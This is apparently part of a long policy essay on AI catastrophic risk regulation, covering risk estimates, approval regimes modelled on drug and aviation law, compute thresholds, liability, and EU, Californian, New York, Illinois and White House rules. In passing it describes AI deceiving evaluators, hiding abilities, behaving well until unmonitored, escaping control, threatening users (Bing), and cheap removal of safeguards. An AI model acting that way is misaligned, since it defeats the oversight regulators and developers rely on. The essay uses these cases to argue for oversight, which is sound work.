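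Tokson replies that their principle would strike down a huge number of existing laws. He also thinks the estimates have some basis. Forecasters can break the disaster into steps, such as building extremely capable AI, failing to give it safe goals, and losing out to it as other species have lost out to humans. Each step has imperfect precedents, and multiplying the probabilities gives an overall estimate. Splitting up the problem makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If each of three probabilities could be five times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

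Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that estimates of the risk are unreliable, but they draw too strong a conclusion. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. As one reader commented under the essay, that is hard to claim with confidence if nobody can estimate the risk. Their principle also leaves out the people exposed to the danger. A company that releases a potentially catastrophic system also relies on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and the people it endangers could reasonably disagree. Unreliable estimates therefore count against whichever side has the burden of proof, but they don't show which side should have it.

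### Preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk proved negligible. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation that will work partly on such policies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on how quickly AI improves. They want many kinds of defence, and say that resilience is the most neglected and "must become central".

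Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on making models well behaved or keeping them from the wrong people. Faster software repairs would protect a hospital whether or not an attacker used AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective masks and keeping manual controls for the power grid are also useful whatever the probability of an AI catastrophe. These measures take time to put in place, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, although they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

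Resilience is an incomplete answer to the worst harms because humanity cannot recover from extinction. Screening DNA orders might stop an attack before it begins, but masks and manual controls would be of little use against an AI capable of defeating organised human resistance. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against treating such dangers as a separate class of "speculative risk" that deserves less priority. Resilience is better suited to serious but survivable harms, where governments can also learn from experience.

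### Collecting the missing evidence

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if somebody will collect it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that demanding proof of harm before regulating can keep evidence from being collected, because AI companies control much of it and have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, which other developers could have learned from. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about describing dangers in writing, since opponents may use the documents in court.

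The paper compares the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries called for more research as a way to postpone regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that companies can misuse such demands, but not that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is doing so.

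The more useful part of the argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but treats it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Its fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, requiring outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give careless companies more to fear from a lawsuit.

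Critics may object that such rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. The paper replies that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Both replies are fair, though even paperwork costs small companies more relative to their size.

Regulators can require safety processes and incident reports without knowing the probability of catastrophe. But process rules do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, and years of incident reports might reveal little about the chance of extinction. The argument therefore supports gathering evidence immediately, but does not by itself justify keeping AI off the market.

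### Unknown but not negligible

Someone who believes only that the probability is unknown and not negligible can still apply part of the rule. In the first section's example, the limit for an accident that would kill everyone was about one in eight billion per year. A risk of one in a million would be 8,000 times that limit, so the result is the same whether the forecasters or the AI experts are right. If developers carry the burden of proof, they fail simply because they cannot show that the risk is below the limit.

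To decide how much society should give up to avoid the risk, officials can ask how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a delay costs the world $500 billion, and officials value each life at $1 million. Eight billion lives would be worth $8 quadrillion, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 16,000. If they put that chance at one in 1,000, the delay would have to remove at least a sixteenth of it.

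Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on what people do with the extra time. Developers might use it to improve security and find better ways to assure their systems, but a less careful rival might use it to take the lead, and then the delay could increase the risk. So the evidence Broughel demands that a remedy works is still important, even without a reliable estimate of the danger. The missing probability matters more for a measure that would cause much greater losses, such as a permanent ban, because the ban would have to prevent far more expected harm to justify them.

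A temporary restriction is easier to defend because a government can lift it when the evidence improves, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. But restrictions can outlast the reasons for them, especially if established companies benefit from having fewer competitors. A government that imposes one should therefore state what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction, and require developers to help produce that evidence in the meantime.

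## Requiring proof before release, and what it costs

A government that wants developers to produce the missing evidence can require it before they can sell a product. Under this system, called approval regulation, a product stays off the market while its safety is uncertain, and the company pays for the tests that might settle the question. The United States has applied some form of this rule to medicines since 1938, long enough for researchers to study its benefits and drawbacks.

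### How medicines came to need approval

In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the American drug company S. E. Massengill, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for throat infections. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, reports that the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates. It did not check whether the liquid was poisonous. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous, and more than 100 people died.

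No law required safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days, so officials still had to find a reason to object.

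Thalidomide exposed this weakness. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the sedative to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer handling the American application, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it. But *Certified Safe* still counts 17 affected births in the United States, partly because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for "research", which the 1938 law barely controlled. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug, ended automatic approval when the agency didn't rule in time, brought human trials under supervision, and required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe.

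A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests, then asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. Phase 1 usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients for signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to about 3,000. Together, the trials can take a decade. FDA experts then spend 6 to 10 months reviewing the results and continue to monitor the drug after it goes on sale.

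If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the 3/n rule implies only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. If ten million people take the drug, there could still be 10,000 cases. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a new trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators accept evidence of this strength because drugs harm patients one at a time and doctors can stop prescribing them. AI regulators could also require trials before release, but they would need much stronger evidence to rule out a catastrophe.

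### Three schemes for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea of numerical risk limits from nuclear regulation. *Certified Safe* adapts the steps American regulators use to approve aircraft. *Taking control* would require approval for large models and ban the largest. The last two proposals measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

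| | Wasil and colleagues | *Certified Safe* | *Taking control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A highly capable model that could harm society on a large scale | A plan to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A plan to exceed a "danger threshold"; above 10<sup>24</sup>, only an international consortium may train models |
| What the developer must show | Each type of risk is below the regulator's limit | Training will be secure and predictable, and the finished model meets an agreed list of requirements | The risk of extinction is acceptably low |
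| Who decides | A regulator | A new federal agency, with a board that includes independent experts | Regulators certified by the consortium |
| What happens on failure | No development or deployment until the risk is under control | The agency can pause training, demand more evidence or allow only narrower uses | The developer may not proceed; governments can also shut down models already in use |

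Wasil and colleagues suggest, as examples, that a developer should have to keep the risk of a major biological attack below 1 in 100,000 and the risk of an unexpected economic shock below 1 in 1,000. They don't say whether these limits apply per year, per century or over some other period, which makes a large difference to how strict they are. They also suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control over AI, which they say could lead to extinction. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so that limit allows 80,000 expected deaths, compared with one a year in the first section's example. No one can currently demonstrate that an AI system meets even this relatively loose limit.

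A developer could submit evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. In one test, the developer might receive 100 models that give identical answers to a set of questions. Someone would have secretly trained some of them to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention, and the developer would have to find these by examining the models' internals. Passing would show that the developer's tools can detect planted deception, though deception that arose by accident might look different. The developer would also need good security, a staff culture that takes safety seriously, and a plan for emergencies.

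*Certified Safe* sets out the fullest procedure. Before training, the company describes its design, data, schedule, safety measures and security, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. It then tests saved versions of the model against those predictions. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the agency can require tighter security or stop the training.

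During training, the agency and the company agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The company runs the tests on the finished model. The agency, which has full access, repeats some of them without saying in advance which. If the model fails a requirement, the company can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or seek approval for a narrower use. The approval lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. Afterwards, the agency inspects the company, collects incident reports and can order a recall.

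The predictions are the best part of this scheme because they test the company's understanding before the model is finished. The list of requirements is the weakest part. Aviation rules can require emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after a landing, but nobody can yet write an equally precise rule against an AI deceiving its users. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list and showing that a model complies with it are both unsolved problems.

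*Taking control* suggests some measurable requirements, such as that breaking a model's safeguards should cost more than, say, $100,000. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that retraining could remove some models' safeguards for as little as $200. *Taking control* also suggests that governments practise shutting down AI in an emergency, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

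The two computing limits differ by a factor of 100. In 2024 the largest known model had used on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it would have escaped review under *Certified Safe* and been illegal to train under *Taking control*. Either limit also becomes outdated quickly. In the years before 2024, the computing needed for a given level of ability halved about every eight months, while the price of computing halved about every two years. If a model costs C<sub>0</sub> to train now, the cost of equal ability after t years is

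C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−1.5t</sup> × 2<sup>−0.5t</sup> = C<sub>0</sub> / 4<sup>t</sup>.

At that rate, a model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028 and less than $40,000 in 2030. A regulator who keeps the limit fixed will miss dangerous models that need less computing, and will have to review many more models as computing gets cheaper.

### When nobody can supply the proof

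If no developer can meet the standard, an approval rule amounts to a ban. Cohen and colleagues propose explicitly banning sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They think nobody can test these agents reliably, because a dangerous one may behave well until it is free to act. Under their proposal, governments would require developers to report relevant work and would strictly control the resources needed to build such agents. CFG also argues for acting before development, because a model can leak from a laboratory that never meant to release it, as Meta's LLaMA did.

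One legal criticism of proposed AI bans is that many define the forbidden system by its outcome, for example as any AI that could cause human extinction. Nobody could prove in advance that a particular system met this definition, and no court would exist after an extinction to enforce the ban. Arms control relies on things that inspectors can measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and an export-control agreement restricts missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An AI ban needs a similar limit on something that can be measured before a catastrophe.

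Cohen and colleagues partly meet this criticism by naming a type of system, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "sufficiently capable" and "long-term". Companies already use reinforcement learning to train agents for multi-step software projects. A broad definition would ban those products, while a narrow one would let a company avoid the ban by calling its long-term planner a coding assistant.

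A limit on training computation is easy to check before anyone builds the agent, but it gives regulators little information about how the agent plans. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a system's agency and setting a legal maximum, as governments do for vehicle emissions. Agency is closer than training computation to the property that makes planners dangerous. However, a regulator can measure it only once the system exists, and a capable agent might hide its abilities during the measurement.

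Companies would also look for loopholes, as they do in tax law. Since 2013, Britain has dealt with some tax loopholes through a general rule against abusive arrangements, which can apply even when a scheme follows the letter of the law. An AI law could combine a fixed computing limit with a power to stop projects designed to evade it, though that power would make honest developers less certain of what the law allows. Penalties would also have to be severe, because a $1 billion fine would hardly deter a company that expected to earn $100 billion from a forbidden system.

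Enforcement is easiest against the largest projects, because only a few companies make the specialised chips and a huge data centre is hard to hide. *Keep the Future Human* proposes building limits into the chips on both training and running models. Stopping someone from turning an existing language model into a planner is harder, because most of the expensive training is already done. It would mean controlling the language models too, including products that millions of people use. A ban on these agents could probably stop a large company for some years, but as computing gets cheaper, the ban would have to cover more and more people to remain effective.

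### What approval has cost in medicine

When a drug harms people, newspapers report it and Congress asks who approved it. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in a 1973 study. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman found little sign that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and estimated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who studied why new drugs reached Britain sooner, estimated that a single heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker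 withdrew the tablets in Britain in the mid-1970s.

The law was only one reason for the decline in new drugs. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the productivity of drug companies' research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, where regulation tightened less. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold fall suggests.

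The number of useful new drugs also did not fall as much as the total number of new drugs. The 1962 law required the FDA to check whether drugs already on the market worked. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

The FDA later reduced the delay without dropping the requirement for proof. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. According to *Certified Safe*, the median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had taken at most 56,000. An AI regulator with too few experts would cause similar avoidable delays, and *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government.

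### The dispute over nuclear costs

Critics of approval regulation also point to American nuclear power, where construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s as regulators added requirements, some while plants were being built. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

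These figures do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, because a change in the rules can also create more work for supervisors. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that costs there had fallen over several decades. The country built standard designs repeatedly, which suggests that stable rules and repetition matter as much as the need for approval. Critics questioned the Korean figures because the industry had supplied them. *Certified Safe* accepts that regulation slowed American nuclear power, but notes that slow growth in electricity generation may also have contributed to the industry's decline.

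The harm that caution can do also depends on what people use instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mainly by replacing coal. If strict rules keep a coal plant running in place of a reactor, more people can die even if every rule makes reactors safer. A regulator who delays an AI system that finds new medicines should likewise count the patients who would have benefited.

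### Who would pay for delay in AI

An 11-month review would be far more disruptive for AI than for drugs. If a company finished a new model every six months, each would be nearly two generations old by the time it was approved for sale. *Certified Safe* proposes shortening the wait by planning the tests during training and reviewing results as they arrive. Most tests of a model also take far less time than a clinical trial. These savings are plausible for known dangers, but they do not help where researchers first have to invent the test.

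A fixed cost of review favours large companies. If approval costs $10 million, it adds 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million model but only 1 per cent to that of a $1 billion model. Experienced applicants also tend to get faster decisions. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, warns that precautionary rules can justify protectionism and stifle innovation. OpenAI's support for licensing, which Sam Altman expressed to the US Senate in 2023, does not reassure those who fear that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors.

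Supporters of approval reply that only a few wealthy companies can afford to train a model above a high computing limit. That argument works as long as the limit stays high, but the falling cost of training creates pressure to lower it. Governments could also subsidise reviews for newcomers.

AEI prefers rules for particular applications to a general rule for models. A hospital regulator can judge a diagnostic tool much more easily than a general agency can judge everything a model might do. But application rules would not stop someone from stealing a model before anyone has built a product with it, and they might not cover a company's internal use of the model.

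Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be the hardest to get approved. Since nobody can recall the copies, a cautious regulator would approve an open release only if the model stayed safe even after someone removed its safeguards. This standard would block some models that could be sold safely as a service, and universities and small companies would lose tools they can study and adapt.

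By contrast, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the US government would exempt these models from its planned voluntary reviews. The exemption makes sense only if the models add little to what people can already do.

The main political objection to requiring proof before release has been foreign competition. In July, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). His reason, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), was that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the American lead over China. The United States would lose the most if it delayed its own companies by longer than their lead while a rival faced no similar rule.

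Approval need not disadvantage American companies at home, since the government could require the same proof for foreign models, as the FDA does for foreign drugs. American companies would still be at a disadvantage abroad. But the rules might also help protect the American lead, because *Certified Safe* would require security strong enough to make theft by a foreign government harder. Neither measure would resolve the military concern, which would probably take an agreement between the countries involved.

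American companies have faced delay and uncertainty even without a formal approval process. Two weeks after its report on Krishnan, PYMNTS reported in *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) that officials were considering a safety regulator after complaints about curbs on new models. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described doubts about whether the planned voluntary reviews were really voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the government had finalised its framework in August without publishing it. With a published approval procedure, companies would at least know what evidence they need and when to expect a decision.

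### Liability and insurance

Governments could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Each company, which knows its product best, would then choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Under negligence law, victims must show that the company was careless, which is difficult when even its engineers cannot explain what the model did. *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get legal protection, giving companies a reason to build those instead.

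Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. If harm H happens with probability p and the company has assets A, its expected payment is

p × min(H, A).

Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a precaution would lower the probability by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society but saves the company only $5 billion in expected payments. If the precaution costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about profit will refuse it. The threat of a lawsuit does nothing to deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

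The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking an uninsurable disaster. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A court could add $1 billion, the expected damage from the disaster. The company would have to pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and the method works only if smaller accidents come first.

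Governments could also require companies to buy insurance. An insurer has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, but it needs accident records to set a fair price. It also has limited assets, and an AI disaster could lead to claims on all its policies at once.

The insurance required by American nuclear law falls far short of the cost of the worst accidents. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of cover, and after an accident all the operators would contribute more, up to a total of about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The American scheme would have covered less than a tenth of that. Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above the limit.

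A stricter law could require a company to insure fully against the worst disaster its AI system might cause. If no insurer would sell that policy, the company could not release the system, so insurers would in effect decide which AI to approve. They would need the same evidence of safety as a public regulator, but would not have a regulator's duty to consider the people the system might benefit or harm.

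## What current laws and agreements require

A law that demanded proof of safety in proportion to harm would have four features. Developers would have to show that a product was safe before releasing it. A regulator would state how much risk was acceptable, somebody other than the developer would check the evidence, and an authority could refuse permission or withdraw it later. The rules for airliners have all four features, but no law on frontier models in the European Union, the United States or Britain has all four. China has required a government review of public chatbots since 2023, but the reviewers mainly look for forbidden content.

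### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different rules for different uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four tiers. The top tier bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The second covers "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. In the third, developers mostly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The fourth covers everything else, such as spam filters, and adds almost no new duties.

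Most of the bans do not depend on missing proof. Social scoring would still be illegal if it never made a mistake, because legislators objected to the practice itself. The newest ban, on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse, took effect in December 2026 and is closer to the rule. It also makes a general image generator illegal if it could foreseeably produce such material and its developer has not added adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the danger.

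Developers assess most high-risk systems themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies to seven of the eight listed areas of use, including education, employment and law enforcement. In the eighth, biometrics, some systems need an outside assessor. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual checks.

Developers don't need permission from authorities to sell a self-assessed system, but authorities can act once it is on sale. The European Commission's *Article 83* lets them restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if the developer doesn't supply missing documents or registrations. They can also act against a system that follows every rule but still endangers people.

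### How much reduction is enough

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as amended, requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before selling it (European Commission, *Article 9*). Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level, and in most cases the developer decides. The developer must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, such as a maximum error rate, but usually chooses those too.

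Legislators disagreed about when a developer may stop reducing risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce it "as far as possible" through design. Suppose a program marks a million exams a year and wrongly fails 1,000 students. Adding a second program to check the first would halve the mistakes but double the cost. Read literally, the proposal would have made the developer add it, then look for a third program that caught a few more. The European Parliament's amendments would have allowed some weighing of costs and benefits, as British law does when a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

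The final version of the Act requires developers to reduce risk as far as is "technically feasible", but also mentions an "appropriate balance" between measures. It doesn't set an acceptable number of mistakes, so a strict court could decide that the second program is feasible and therefore compulsory, while a lenient one could accept 1,000 mistakes if the developer had good reasons.

Article 9 also covers "only those" risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. This limit makes sense for a maker of exam software, who can't be responsible for everything that goes wrong in a school. But if nobody can reduce a severe danger, Article 9, read literally, doesn't require the developer to manage it, whereas the rule requiring proof of safety would keep the product off the market.

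### When the standards are late

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail, and a developer who follows the official ones is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

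The EU responded by postponing the high-risk duties. For listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, the EU delayed the duties because the standards and the national authorities were late, and because keeping the original date would have greatly increased companies' costs. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the European Parliament backed its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45.

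If a type of system was lawfully on sale before the new date, companies can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from the requirements for years.

European aviation regulators handled a similar problem by keeping machine learning out of critical aircraft parts until someone developed an accepted method of assuring it. With the AI Act, the EU postponed the rules while the products stayed on sale. The comparison is a little unfair, because a faulty recruitment program can't kill 200 people at once, as a faulty aircraft part can, and European laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to it. But the postponement also covers AI that controls critical infrastructure, where the harm could be much worse.

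Some critics think the Act was too strict from the start. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". On that view, the delay gave companies more time to prepare for rules that will still be excessive when they take effect.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which are difficult to place in a tier because they have many uses. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, try to make the model misbehave in tests, protect it from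 theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept, and leave a margin for error. It may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company sends a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release, but doesn't need the office's approval.

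Of all the current rules for frontier models, this code comes closest to requiring proof of safety before release, but each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. One company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a biological attack and another only 1 in 100,000, and both could follow the code. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", since following one does not create a presumption of compliance, as following a standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for these models.

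The European Commission's strongest power, set out in *Article 93*, is to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk, it must carry out an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". The developer has to assess the risk before release, but afterwards the burden of proof is largely on the Commission.

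The Commission has a small role before some products reach the market. It assesses a high-risk system itself if the system needs an outside assessment and falls under the AI Office's supervision, for example because one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. This applies to few products and does not cover the release of the model.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

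SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, was closer to the rule than any state law since. It would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong security, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of such harm would have been illegal. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked every year that developers were complying.

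Legislators had already softened the bill in August 2024. Partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic, they replaced its requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm with one of "reasonable care". Meeting the new standard depends on the developer's conduct rather than on how good the evidence of safety is, so a developer who has tried everything available meets it even if no method can show that the model is safe. The change therefore removed the part of the bill that could have kept such a model off the market, although the ban on unreasonable risk remained. The amendments also limited most fines to cases where the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

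Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he said that rules should follow evidence of what AI can do. His point about size is good, since the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. But developers of general-purpose models often don't know what settings people will use them in, so a law based on settings would struggle with the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

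Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but differs most in what it requires of developers. Since January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

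SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits, and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. But the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The developer may weaken that framework if it publishes the change and explains why.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

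Illinois has adopted the independent audit requirement that California dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law sets rules for auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers will also have to maintain an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and send their directors a quarterly summary.

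*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the audits as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is an improvement, but the auditors will check whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. The law requires the framework to include risk thresholds and lets the company set them. A company could tolerate a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, follow its procedures and pass the audit.

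The fines are also small. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.002 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. The law gives victims no right to sue and does not let the state refuse permission for a model.

All three states define catastrophic risk in much the same way. It is the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the AI carries out without supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a model that gave bad medical advice to a million people and harmed 1,000 of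 them one at a time.

Levi and colleagues describe state AI laws as a "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these three laws have in effect created a national standard. The second view seems more accurate for frontier models, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate version for each state. Audits required by Illinois could therefore benefit people everywhere. A federal law could still replace the state rules. SB 315 lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict.

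### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

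The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, both to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

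On paper, the companies will therefore have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. They must also hire them before the standards for internal controls are due, so it isn't clear what the first audits will measure. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

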